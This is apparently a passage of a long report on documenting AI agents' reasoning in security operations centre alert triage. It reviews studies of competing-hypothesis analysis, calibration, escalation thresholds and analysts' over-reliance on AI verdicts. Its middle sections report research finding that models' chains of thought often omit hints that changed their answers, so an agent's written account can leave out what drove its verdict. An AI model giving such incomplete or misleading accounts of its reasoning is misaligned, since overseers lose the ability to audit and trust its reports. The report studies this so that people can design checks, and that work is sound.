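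The analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew that the tribes made up 5, 20, 30 and 45 per cent of the population. They also knew which of 12 traits the man had, such as speaking a particular language, and how common each trait was in each tribe. If the traits are independent within each tribe, Bayes' rule gives the four tribes probabilities of 8, 15, 46 and 31 per cent.

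*The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) later examined the same analysts' written working. The table combines both sets of results.

| | ACH group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Average error of each probability (0 is perfect) | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Average total of the four probabilities (should be 100%) | 177% | 154% |
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
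| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Took account of how diagnostic the clues were | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked how far the conclusion depended on key assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

ACH did not make the analysts more accurate. The control group's average error was slightly smaller, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Both groups did better than random answers, which would have had an average error of 0.33, but only about a third of the analysts in either group chose the right tribe.

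ACH did help analysts judge the evidence. Their ratings of each clue's usefulness correlated at 0.68 with a mathematical measure of usefulness, compared with 0.17 in the control group. But within the ACH group, the analysts who rated the clues best were hardly more accurate than the others. Mandel and colleagues suggest that analysts using ACH focus on one piece of evidence at a time and then have only a poor rule for combining the pieces.

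Only 5 of the 25 trained analysts counted just the evidence against each hypothesis, as ACH requires, while 19 added up the evidence on both sides. In the control group, 14 analysts drew a matrix with Heuer's layout unprompted. The trial therefore tested the course and its scoring rule more than the effect of having a matrix.

The trial also couldn't test whether ACH helps people think of missing hypotheses, which may be what matters most in a SOC, because the instructions named all four tribes. Mandel and colleagues see no reason why ACH would do better on messier problems. That is plausible for weighing evidence, but their experiment provides little evidence about whether a list of alternatives would have made someone at 3CX consider that the app might really contain malware.

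Dividing each analyst's four probabilities by their total, so that they added up to 100 per cent, reduced the average error from 0.23 to 0.13. Part of that gain is automatic, since similar corrections also improve random numbers. Still, software can easily make the correction whenever an agent gives probabilities for competing hypotheses.

Karvetski and Mandel tried a more realistic task with 227 Canadian university graduates, who took part online and were not intelligence analysts. In each of six cases, participants judged whether a graffiti suspect was a gang member or a street artist. The evidence was a background check and reports from two informants, with labels such as "likely" or "completely reliable" instead of percentages.

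Participants first translated these labels into probabilities, so the researchers could apply Bayes' rule to each person's figures. Suppose someone took "likely" to mean 75 per cent, and rated the best informant 95 per cent reliable and the weakest 55 per cent. If the background check and the weakest informant pointed to a street artist but the best informant reported a gang member, that person should have put the probability of a gang member at 84 per cent.

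The ACH group did no better on any measure. Both groups were too cautious, because their answers averaged 13 percentage points from 50% when their own figures justified 33. Participants using ACH were slightly less consistent when the same case was presented again with the two labels swapped, though the difference was on the edge of statistical significance. They also let uninformative evidence sway them. A claim they considered equally likely to be true or false still had about a third of the effect of one that was certain.

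The layout of the matrix may be part of the problem. In another experiment, 161 students and staff at a British university read the same evidence in one of three layouts: Heuer's matrix, a matrix with the hypotheses as rows, or plain text. In one task, one hypothesis had the most support, but another came out ahead when the evidence against each was also weighed. Most readers of Heuer's matrix chose the first, as did most readers of the plain text, but most of those who saw the hypotheses as rows chose the second. Reading along a row may make it easier to take in all the evidence about one hypothesis, but this is a single result from a short exercise.

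The same research found that analysts may need less protection from one-sided thinking than Heuer assumed. Of 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets, 66 per cent weighed the evidence on both sides, and 19 per cent relied on supporting evidence alone.

### Does a matrix help someone else find the mistake?

Defenders of ACH can reply that these experiments measure the wrong thing, because a matrix lets others review the reasoning even if it doesn't improve the first analyst's judgement. Heuer himself describes the matrix as an audit trail, and says that people who disagree can use it to find exactly where they differ. That would be the main reason to include a matrix in an AI agent's investigation record.

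The trials with British analysts and Canadian graduates did not test this claim, because they scored the person who filled in the matrix and had no second person look for the errors. Dhami and colleagues report little evidence that ACH helps people work together. In one study they describe, nine groups of three students used a shared version of ACH, and every group still showed signs of confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes). But no group worked without ACH, so the study can't show whether the matrix reduced the bias.

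Dhami and colleagues also describe a more relevant test with 20 students. Some used ordinary ACH, and others used a version that asked them to write out their conclusions, the premises behind them, and critical questions about the argument. The second group stated their assumptions more explicitly, and their reasoning was easier to repeat. This suggests that a grid of ratings alone may leave out much of what a reviewer needs. It is unclear whether the additions made the students' conclusions more accurate.

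In the British trial, nine of the 25 analysts in the ACH group reached a conclusion that did not match their own matrix. A reviewer who checked only the ratings in those cases would have missed the actual basis for the conclusion. But the researchers could see the mismatch because they had the matrices. Software could likewise compare an agent's verdict with its ratings and flag any ticket where they disagree.

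None of these participants had an AI agent to fill in the matrix. An agent would spare the analyst that tedious work, but the analyst would then be judging the agent's ratings without having thought through the evidence. A row of plausible ratings can still be wrong, so each rating needs a short reason and a link to the log entry.

### Evidence without a recommendation

An AI system could also help analysts compare hypotheses without giving a verdict. Miller (2023) introduces this idea in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* with two imaginary friends. Bluster always tells you what to do and then defends the advice. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you the evidence for and against it. When Miller asked more than 100 audience members which friend they would prefer, only three chose Bluster. Yet most AI decision tools work like Bluster, giving a recommendation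 and then the reasons for it.

Miller calls this alternative "evaluative AI". The system may narrow the options to a few plausible ones, but the person chooses which to examine and makes the decision. In his example of a skin lesion, the system reduces seven possible diagnoses to three. For one type of cancer, it lists the evidence in favour (the lesion's colour, location, scarring and occasional bleeding) and the evidence against (its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour). *Visual Evaluative AI* describes a working tool of this kind for skin images that shows users the evidence for and against each diagnosis.

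The tool in *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) measures each clue by its weight of evidence, which is the logarithm of a ratio:

log [P(clue | hypothesis) ÷ P(clue | any other hypothesis)]

A positive weight supports the hypothesis, a negative weight counts against it, and zero means the clue is not diagnostic. With natural logarithms and the invented figures for the clerk, the sign-in has a weight of about 1.1 in favour of a takeover, and the mail rule has a weight of about 4.7.

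*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested the approach with 302 members of the public. Each judged whether 12 houses had sold for a low, medium or high price, with help from an AI model that was wrong about half of them. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence on it. A second group saw the same evidence without the prediction. The third group saw the evidence on all three price bands and no prediction, as Miller had proposed.

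| What the group saw | Agreed with the model when it was wrong | Disagreed when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its evidence | 74% | 18% |
| Evidence only | 54% | 41% |
| Evidence on all three price bands | 53% | 24% |

The third group also gave the most accurate probabilities, by a small margin, and took no longer than the others. But the two groups that saw no prediction agreed with the model's mistakes about equally often, so the improvement over the first group seems to come from hiding the prediction. Showing the evidence on every price band mainly helped people agree with the model when it was right.

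An investigation record that opens with a verdict would give analysts both a prediction and the evidence on all the alternatives. No group in Le and colleagues' study saw both, so it is unclear whether listing the alternatives would still protect an analyst who has already read "account takeover, high severity".

The model's high error rate also makes Miller's approach look better. If the percentages in the table stayed the same for a model that was wrong less than about a quarter of the time, the third group's extra disagreements with right predictions would outnumber the wrong predictions it avoided.

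Comparing hypotheses does not help much if the evidence is misleading. The correct price for one house was high, but there was strong evidence against that price, and all the evidence on the medium price was positive. In a second experiment, 95 other people explained their choices, and everyone who saw the evidence on all three prices chose medium.

Miller expects the approach to suit important decisions that come up rarely enough for people to explore the options, and accepts that recommendations may work better for decisions made at scale. He also concedes that the approach may take more mental effort, and that people who ignore an AI's explanations may ignore its evidence too. A tier-1 analyst with hundreds of alerts therefore probably needs a verdict, while a tier-2 analyst with one difficult case could use an agent as Miller proposes.

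### What to write down

For each hypothesis, the record should give its current standing, the evidence that put it there, and a finding that would change it. The entries for the clerk's ticket might look like this:

| Hypothesis | Standing and reason | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Account takeover | Most likely. A rule began forwarding invoices outside the company seven minutes after an unfamiliar sign-in. | The clerk confirms creating the rule and gives a reason that the finance department can verify. |
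| Clerk using a VPN | Rejected for now. Late work would explain the sign-in but not the rule. | The VPN's log shows a session for the clerk at 02:14, and the rule came from that session. |
| IT job | Open. The change-ticket query failed. | A ticket covers work on this mailbox that night. |
| Fraud by the clerk | Open. The agent has not investigated it. | The outside address turns out to belong to the clerk. |

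The reason for rejecting a hypothesis should be evidence. "No sign of an IT job" would be a poor reason here, because the agent has not been able to look for one. It also helps to state in advance what finding would revive a rejected hypothesis, because, as Heuer points out, this makes the finding harder to explain away later.

Heuer considers more than seven hypotheses unmanageable, and a routine alert needs far fewer. A reasonable minimum is one explanation that contradicts the agent's verdict. If the agent escalates the alert, it should name the most plausible harmless cause. If it dismisses the alert, it should name the most plausible attack and the evidence against it.

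The last column is especially useful when the SOC dismisses a ticket. For example, if the SOC closes the clerk's ticket as VPN use, it can set the SIEM to reopen the ticket when someone signs in to another employee's account from the same address.

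## How should the record set out its reasoning and its confidence?

A list of evidence and hypotheses does not show how the agent got from one to the other, or how sure it is. Saving the model's chain of thought, the intermediate steps that many models write out before they answer, would not be enough to fill this gap, because the chain often leaves out something that changed the answer.

### Can the model's own reasoning serve as the record?

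*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, tested whether models' chains of thought mention what influenced their answers. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought would mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chains mentioned it in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39 per cent. The chains that left the hint out tended to be longer, so a long explanation may still be incomplete.

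Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment with 12 models that anyone can download. The hints always pointed to a wrong answer, for example by claiming that a Stanford professor favoured it or that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. The hints changed the answer 10,276 times, and the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of those cases. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent.

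DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent this time, almost twice the earlier figure. Young's suggested explanations are more explicit hints, a possible change in the model, and a new test that accepted more kinds of acknowledgement. The scoring method matters. A second method, which looked for keywords before asking a panel of models, put the overall rate at 82.6 per cent for the same answers. For the professor hint, the two methods gave 53.9 and 97.3 per cent. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that researchers measure faithfulness through proxies, and that a gain on one proxy may not carry over to another. No single percentage from these tests is therefore worth quoting as a measure of a model's faithfulness.

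Chains of thought were least likely to mention the hint about the model's own earlier answer (35.5 per cent), followed by the professor's opinion. An agent that triages alerts in a SOC sees similar hints, such as an old ticket that it closed as harmless or a senior analyst's note that an address is fine. It could follow the note and then write several paragraphs about log entries without mentioning it.

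Young also counted keywords separately in the chain and in the final answer. The hint appeared in about 87.5 per cent of chains but only 28.6 per cent of answers. For gpt-oss-120b, from the same family as the model in the university SOC's agent, the figures were 93 and 0 per cent. Young concludes that models suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked for a choice among four options, and a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning. The gap matters to analysts in either case, because the report they see is the final answer.

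Those hints all arrived in the user's question, whereas a SOC agent gets most of its information from tools. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) compares hints in the user's message with the same hints in the result of a tool call. The researchers asked 15 downloadable models for views on matters such as a county vote about resettling refugees, and supplied text that revealed the user's own leanings. When the answer followed those leanings, the researchers checked whether the chain of thought recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the user.

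On all 15 models, the chain of thought recorded that decision less often when the text came from a tool. It also recorded it less often when the model had to infer the preference from raw emails or browsing history instead of reading a summary. This may matter for a SOC agent, which constantly reads raw tool output, but a user's politics are very different from a log entry, and nobody seems to have run this test on security alerts.

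Instructions did not reliably fix the problem. Gema and colleagues told the models to attribute every relevant fact to its source and explain how it shaped the answer. The instruction narrowed the gap in openness between tool results and user messages on seven models and widened it on four. On four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the chains became less open about the user's message. A SOC that adds "cite everything that influenced you" to its agent's instructions should not assume the agent will comply.

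Even when a chain of reasoning mentions every influence, its steps may have little effect on the answer. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took chains that had led to correct answers, inserted a misleading statement into one step, removed everything after it and had the model continue from there. Given similar misleading statements, the small model Gemma-2-9B went on to a wrong answer in 6.5 per cent of cases on school mathematics, 22 per cent on general knowledge and 41 per cent on harder reasoning problems. On easy questions it mostly ignored the written steps. A second small model showed the same pattern, while a third, trained to reason, followed the false steps less often.

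If larger models behave similarly, the written steps for a routine alert may have little effect on the verdict. They matter a great deal on a difficult alert, where an early mistake is likely to affect the verdict.

A SOC should save the model's chain of thought where the software exposes it, because it has some value to engineers. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' explanations of their own answers help an observer predict how they will answer related questions. But the chain of thought should not be the investigation record. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a model to classify 1,000 papers about chains of thought, and estimate that about 22 per cent make a central claim that depends on the chain being a true account of how the model works.

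### An unfaithful account can contain a sound argument

Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku while it added 36 and 59. Part of the model's method resembled a lookup table, with an entry for "something near 36 plus something near 60". When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the units, carrying the one and adding the tens.

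That account is unfaithful, but it is a valid argument, and anyone can check it just as they can check the route drawn through the maze. Six plus nine is 15, and three plus five plus the carried one is nine, so the sum is 95.

In a worse case from the same paper, the model received a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. It worked backwards from the hint and invented arithmetic that ended in 4. A reader who redid the derivation instead of trusting it would find the false step.

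Suppose the agent on the clerk's ticket reads an old note that finance staff often work late, concludes from it that the alert is harmless, and then writes an argument about the VPN that leaves out the note. The case for dismissal is still good if the VPN log shows the clerk's session at 02:14 and the mail log links the forwarding rule to that session and to a genuine business request.

Even if every citation is accurate, the argument may be one-sided, because the agent may have stopped searching once it found support for the answer it already had. The note will also influence the next ticket, where there may be no VPN session to find. An engineer who reads the written argument would then look for a fault in the VPN search and leave the note in place.

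A SOC can look for such hidden causes by experiment. *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems* (2026) describes a detector that, like the Holmes system, has to copy its evidence word for word from its input. The researchers tested faithfulness separately by measuring sufficiency, which is whether the verdict stays the same when the model sees only the cited evidence, and comprehensiveness, which is how much the verdict changes when that evidence is removed. The same approach works for a suspected cue. If deleting the note about late work changes the verdict on the clerk's ticket, the note influenced the verdict, regardless of the reasons the agent gave.

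In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026), an AI judge scored how well models' explanations matched descriptions of the real attacks. The average scores were between 3.79 and 4.64 out of 5, depending on the task, but they cover only activity that the models had correctly flagged. An analyst would also need to know how convincing the explanations are when the model is wrong.

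### Writing an argument that someone can check

Intelligence agencies have long had to write conclusions for readers who cannot repeat the work. The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies, sets rules for this in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). The directive requires analysts to distinguish between underlying information, assumptions and judgements. An assumption is a supposition that frames or supports an argument. A judgement is a conclusion drawn from information, analysis and assumptions.

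Analysts must state an assumption explicitly when the argument depends on it or when it fills an important gap in the information. They should also explain what would follow if the assumption proved wrong. Reports must put the main message first, include contrary information, and explain any change from an earlier report. According to ODNI's page on *IC Analytic Standards*, the Director approved the standards again in June 2023.

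Applied to the clerk's ticket, the rules might produce an argument like this:

| No. | Kind | Claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Information | At 02:14, the account signed in from a hosting company's address that it had not used in the previous 30 days. | The sign-in entry, and a search of the 30 days before it |
| 2 | Information | At 02:21, a new rule began forwarding invoices outside the company. | The mail log entry |
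| 3 | Assumption | Whoever signed in at 02:14 created the rule. | The timing only. The agent has not compared session identifiers. |
| 4 | Assumption | Finance staff very rarely create such rules. | No count. The agent used a guess of 0.2 per cent. |
| 5 | Judgement | An intruder very likely controlled the account. | Claims 1 to 4. An intruder has an obvious use for the rule, and a clerk working late seldom would. |

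Numbering the claims lets an analyst say exactly which step they dispute. They can accept claims 1 and 2 and still reject the step to claim 5. If the session identifiers show that the rule came from the clerk's normal laptop session, claim 3 is false and claim 5 loses much of its support, but claims 1 and 2 are still true. If claim 4 is wrong by a factor of ten, the probability of a takeover falls from 86 to 48 per cent, as in the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule.

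The argument follows a logical order rather than a chronological one, which is another difference from a chain of thought. An agent may have tried six searches before it found the mail rule. Those searches belong in the search log, where the analyst can look at them after reading the argument.

Directive 203 is a professional standard, and its text cites no experiment on whether it improves judgements. There is some experimental evidence for structure in SOC work. Kersten, Mulders and colleagues (2023), in *'Give Me Structure'*, worked with senior analysts at a commercial SOC in Eindhoven to divide the investigation of a network alert into four stages:

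1. Relevance: how specific and how old is the detection rule, and does the SOC's agreement with the customer cover this machine?
2. Other alerts: has the same alert fired before, and what else fired around that time?
3. Context: what do the logs and the traffic show about the targeted machine?
4. Attack evidence: what was the attack meant to do, who was behind it, and did it succeed?

Ten junior analysts then judged 80 alerts each. Five had been trained in the process and filled in a worksheet entry for each of its 13 steps, while the other five worked as usual. A more senior analyst had labelled 50 of the alerts, so 100 of each group's answers could be marked.

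The analysts who used the process got 92 of the 100 alerts right, and the other group got 82. All of the difference came from the 44 alerts worth escalating, where the first group got 39 right and the second got 29. Both groups got 53 of the other 56 right.

Kersten and colleagues summarise this as being 2.5 times more likely to be accurate, but that figure compares odds. The probability of a right answer rose by ten percentage points, from 82% without the process to 92% with it. The odds rose from 82:18 to 92:8, an increase of about 2.5 times.

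The analysts' notes show how the structure may have helped. One analyst working without it dismissed a real botnet alert because the connection contained only ten packets, "below 50". That limit came from alerts about password guessing. Analysts without the structure typically dismissed an alert after a single step like this. But the structure also caused a false alarm when an analyst escalated an alert because one step lacked evidence, even though nearly all the others pointed to harmless activity.

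The experiment was small and not randomised. The first five recruits got the process and the next five did not. Two people in the second group made 11 of its 18 errors. The first group also had extra instruction, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the worksheet.

In a follow-up, *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert*, Kersten, Beelen and colleagues (2025) listened to five analysts think aloud through 400 investigations. The analysts often relied on assumptions without considering all the relevant evidence, and jumped back and forth between screens. The researchers then built a support tool around the four stages and tested it in a second study with four analysts and 36 investigations. On alerts from real attacks, analysts who had the tool gathered more of the relevant information with fewer actions.

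Both studies concern people, and an agent may not benefit in the same way. But a record with an entry for each stage would at least let an analyst notice if the agent had dismissed an alert without checking the other alerts from that night.

### How much should the agent write?

A full argument takes time to generate and read. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage*, tried to shorten it with a system called AIDR. They first had a model write 10 to 15 steps of reasoning for each training alert. Then they measured how sensitive the probability of the correct label was to each step, and kept the three to five steps with the most influence relative to their length. Finally, they trained models to write such short lists from the start.

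AIDR graded the risk of 94.2 per cent of alerts correctly and took 2.31 seconds for each. A model trained to write long chains of reasoning graded 90.1 per cent correctly and took 3.89 seconds. The paper gives conflicting figures for how much less text AIDR wrote. Its main results show 29 per cent fewer tokens than the long chains, but the abstract reports a saving of 68 per cent.

Shorter reasoning probably did not cause the gain in accuracy. AIDR also sends each alert to a model that specialises in that kind of threat. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the specialists with one general model, accuracy fell to 88.5 per cent, slightly lower than with long reasoning chains. Saving about a second and a half also matters little to an analyst who spends ten minutes on an alert.

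A bigger concern is that the method keeps the steps that help the model reach the right label, which are not necessarily the steps a reader needs to check that label. A failed query may barely affect the label, but the analyst still needs to know about it. The method may also remove contrary evidence, since doing so can make the label look more certain. Zhao and colleagues write that short lists reduce the load on analysts, but they report no test with analysts.

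Shorter reasoning is not necessarily less faithful, according to *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), which bases this on tests with medical questions that contain cues such as a colleague's opinion.

For the SOC, the sensible compromise is a record that opens with the verdict and a few numbered claims, then gives the queries, results and rejected hypotheses. The agent can shorten the wording of the opening, but it should never leave out an assumption, a failed query or the best evidence against the verdict to save space.

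### Probability and the strength of the evidence

"High confidence" can mean that an attack is very probable or that the agent has good evidence for its estimate, and one can be true without the other. An agent that has seen only the alert might put the chance of an attack at 5 per cent because about 5 per cent of that rule's alerts are real attacks. Another might reach the same figure after checking the VPN, the laptop and the change tickets. A single phone call could overturn the first estimate but probably not the second.

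ODNI keeps the two apart by forbidding analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. For likelihood, it fixes the meaning of each term:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

For the clerk's ticket, the agent could write: "An account takeover is very likely (86 per cent). Confidence in this estimate is low because the change-ticket query failed and two of the inputs are guesses."

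The second sentence is more useful if the agent works out how far the estimate could move. Suppose the IT department files a ticket for 90 per cent of its mailbox jobs, and there is a 0.5 per cent chance of finding a ticket for that mailbox and night if the department wasn't responsible. If the query succeeds and finds a ticket, the probability of a takeover drops from 86 per cent to about 8 per cent. If it finds none, the probability rises to about 90 per cent. The 86 per cent estimate is therefore not firm, because one unanswered query could cut it to about a tenth of its value.

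Many systems report a single number that mixes the two meanings. AIDA's confidence value, for example, is its Strategist's level of confidence that the evidence supports the thesis. The thesis may be that the alert is harmless, so the value is not the probability of an attack. In the mail-login case, the Strategist gave a wrong thesis a confidence of 0.95.

A stated probability is useful only if it corresponds to how often attacks occur. A system is calibrated if, for every value p,

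P(attack | the system states p) = p

If a calibrated system gives each of 1,000 alerts a 5 per cent probability of being an attack, about 50 of them will be attacks. To be useful, the system must also give attacks higher probabilities than harmless alerts. In a SOC where 20 of 10,000 alerts are attacks, a program that gave every alert 0.2 per cent would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help analysts tell the attacks from the harmless alerts.

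If a system's confidence figures are consistently too high or too low, engineers can correct them by fitting a curve that relates past figures to outcomes. They need to refit the curve when the mix of alerts changes.

### When is a probability high enough to escalate?

The answer depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability of an attack, C_miss the cost of dismissing a real attack, and C_false alarm the cost of escalating a harmless alert. Dismissing the alert has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Escalating it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false alarm. Escalation is the cheaper choice when

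p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false alarm

Adding p × C_false alarm to both sides and dividing by the sum of the costs gives

p > C_false alarm ÷ (C_false alarm + C_miss)

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 ÷ 101, or about 1 per cent. If it is ten times as bad, the threshold is 1 ÷ 11, or about 9 per cent.

The formula assumes that a right decision involves no loss and that escalation always stops the attack. If escalation works only half the time, the threshold roughly doubles. The SOC also needs enough people to review the escalated alerts, since at a threshold of 1 per cent, 99 out of 100 borderline alerts are harmless. But the rule still explains why an agent needs much stronger grounds to dismiss an alert than to escalate it, a standard that AIDA's Judge applies.

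It also shows when analysts don't need a precise probability. All four results in the earlier calculation for the clerk's ticket, from 6 to 97 per cent, are above 1 per cent, so analysts who disagree about the starting probability should still agree to escalate. If they found a change ticket, the probability would still be about 8 per cent. That justifies asking IT whether its job created the rule if the cost ratio is 100 to 1, but at 10 to 1 the analyst could close the case.

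Verbal descriptions of probability are too coarse for this decision. In Directive 203, "almost no chance" covers 1 to 5 per cent, so by this rule nearly every alert described this way should go to a more senior analyst. The record should give the probability as a number. It should also give the cost ratio, because the organisation chooses that ratio and the agent has no special knowledge of it.

Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, simulated the effect of such a threshold without involving any analysts. They ran two standard statistical models, a logistic regression and a random forest, on a public network traffic dataset, and assumed that an analyst would follow one of three rules exactly. They weighted a miss ten times as heavily as a false alarm.

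| Rule for escalating | Missed attacks (regression) | False alarms (regression) | Missed attacks (forest) | False alarms (forest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score of at least 0.5 | 23,693 | 12,959 | 27,400 | 12,034 |
| Raw score of at least 0.7 | 32,490 | 9,285 | 27,509 | 7,681 |
| Calibrated probability of at least 0.0909 | 2,286 | 20,396 | 77 | 18,007 |

The lower threshold cut the total cost by 83 per cent for the regression and 93 per cent for the forest, compared with the 0.5 rule. Chowdhury and Tanvir present the three rules as three kinds of screen, and conclude that a badly designed display of confidence leads to missed attacks. The simulation can't support that conclusion, because they assumed how people would react to each screen. The simulation does show how much a threshold of 0.5 can raise the total cost when misses are expensive.

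The recommended screen also has a safety rule that escalates very uncertain alerts even if they fall below the threshold. It defines "very uncertain" as a probability between 0.45 and 0.55, which is always above the 0.0909 threshold, so the rule never applied. The data contained more than 32,000 attacks. Where attacks are rare, lowering the threshold would add many more false alarms for each additional attack caught.

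Calibration matters most near the threshold, where it is also hardest to check. Suppose a SOC reinvestigates 100 alerts that its agent put at 1 per cent and finds no attacks. That would happen 37 per cent of the time if the agent's estimate was right, and 5 per cent of the time if the true rate was 3 per cent. The SOC would need to reinvestigate several hundred such alerts to be reasonably sure that the true rate is not 2 per cent.

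### Listing the gaps

Under Directive 203, analysts should note gaps in their knowledge, explain how these affect the judgement, and name indicators that would change it. AIDA does part of this. When a search neither reveals an attack nor establishes a harmless explanation, the Strategist can record an unresolved gap and use it to choose the next search.

"Further investigation may be needed" is true of nearly every alert. A useful entry names the unanswered question, the possible answers and what each would do to the probability. For the clerk's ticket, using the same invented figures, the list might be:

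| Open question | Effect on the probability of a takeover (now 86%) | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Did IT have work planned on the mailbox? The query timed out. | About 8% if there is a ticket, about 90% if not | Retry the query |
| Was the laptop sending logs when the malware search found nothing? | About 75% if it was, no change if not | Search for an event that certainly happened |
| Did the clerk create the forwarding rule? Nobody has asked. | Possibly below 1% if the finance department confirms a good reason, above 90% if the clerk denies it | Call the clerk on a known number |

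The agent should start with the questions that could change the decision. At a cost ratio of 100 to 1, neither of the first two answers alone would bring the probability below the threshold, so the agent should escalate now instead of holding the ticket until the change-ticket system recovers. The analyst should make the phone call first.

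## Do analysts catch the AI's mistakes when they see its reasons?

Even a careful investigation record is of little use if the analyst closes the ticket because the AI's reasons seem plausible. Over-reliance means accepting an AI system's wrong output when the person could have caught the error. In a Microsoft trial, professional security analysts missed 46 per cent of attacks when the AI wrongly labelled them "not malicious" and gave reasons. Analysts who worked without the AI missed 17 per cent.

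### Microsoft's phishing trial

Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested a Microsoft agent that sorts emails reported by employees as possible phishing, meaning messages that try to trick people into revealing a password or opening something harmful. Bono randomly assigned 167 analysts from outside Microsoft to three groups:

- The control group (52 analysts) got the emails in random order, with no help from AI.
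- The Aware group (56) saw the agent's verdict on the task screen and could open a text file with its reasons. The emails that the agent had judged malicious came first.
- The Blind group (59) got the emails in that same order but did not know that an AI had arranged them.

Each analyst judged whether 25 emails were malicious. For every email, they could open a folder with a screenshot, the full text, a list of links, pictures of the pages behind the links, and safe copies of any attachments. Their pay depended on speed and accuracy, and catching an attack earned four times as many points as clearing a harmless email.

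The emails came from a set of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, of which 11 were malicious. The agent had judged all 93 correctly, so Bono planted some mistakes. To create a wrong dismissal, Bono changed the verdict on a malicious email and replaced the agent's reasons with generic ones that suited the email's content. For one fake Microsoft 365 message, for example, Bono used the reasons the agent had given for a genuine one. Bono also made sure that no detail in the false reasons obviously conflicted with the email.

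Every analyst's 25 emails included one wrong "not malicious" verdict and one wrong "malicious" verdict. In the Aware group, one in five "malicious" verdicts and one in 20 "not malicious" verdicts were wrong, and Bono told the group to expect roughly those error rates.

| Agent's verdict | Aware group gave the same answer | Control group gave the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | 88% | 82% |
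| "Malicious", wrong | 54% | 48% |
| "Not malicious", correct | 86% | 65% |
| "Not malicious", wrong | 46% | 17% |

The control group never saw the AI's verdicts, so its column shows how often analysts would have given those answers anyway. Only the two differences for "not malicious" verdicts were statistically significant. About 26 of the 56 Aware analysts missed the attack that the AI had wrongly dismissed, compared with about nine of the 52 in the control group.

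Bono concludes that analysts did not accept the agent's "malicious" verdicts without checking them. The evidence for this is weak, because each analyst saw only one wrong "malicious" verdict. A true difference of 20 percentage points would also fit the data.

The "not malicious" verdicts seem to have made analysts less suspicious of every email that carried one. Without them, the control group wrongly called 35 per cent of the harmless emails malicious, while the Aware group did so for only 14 per cent. The verdicts therefore prevented many false alarms as well as hiding attacks. A standard measure of how well people tell two kinds of case apart is

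d′ = z(share of attacks caught) − z(share of harmless emails flagged)

where z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. For the dismissed emails, d′ comes to about 1.2 in the Aware group and 1.3 in the control group. The analysts were about equally good at telling attacks from harmless emails with or without the agent, but with it they needed more convincing before they called an email malicious.

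### Can analysts skip the emails that the agent dismisses?

Bono reports that analysts who used the agent found 6.5 times as many attacks per minute as the control group, and that their F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.53 to 0.93. Both figures are based on the assumptions that the agent makes no mistakes and that analysts review only the emails it flags, which is how the product works. Under those assumptions, every email in the queue is an attack, so an analyst cannot raise a false alarm.

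The gain falls to 3.1 times when the agent's precision and recall are both 80 per cent and attacks make up 20 per cent of the emails. In both scenarios, about 83 per cent of the gain comes from the shorter queue and 17 per cent from the verdicts and reasons. At the lower accuracy, recall was 70 per cent with the agent and 79 per cent without it. Bono treats this as no loss of protection because the difference was not significant.

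Bono argues from these results that analysts need not review emails the agent has dismissed, since they mostly agree with it. But the Aware group still caught 54 per cent of the wrongly dismissed attacks, and a SOC that never reviews dismissals would catch none of them.

Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, 120 of which are attacks, roughly the share in Microsoft's sample. An agent with 80 per cent precision and recall would flag 120 emails and dismiss 880, including 24 attacks. At the trial's error rates, the SOC could expect these results from the 880:

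| How the SOC handles the dismissed emails | Attacks caught (of 24) | False alarms (of 856) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reviews them | 0 | 0 |
| Analysts review them with the verdict and reasons | 13 | 120 |
| Analysts review them without the verdict or reasons | 20 | 300 |

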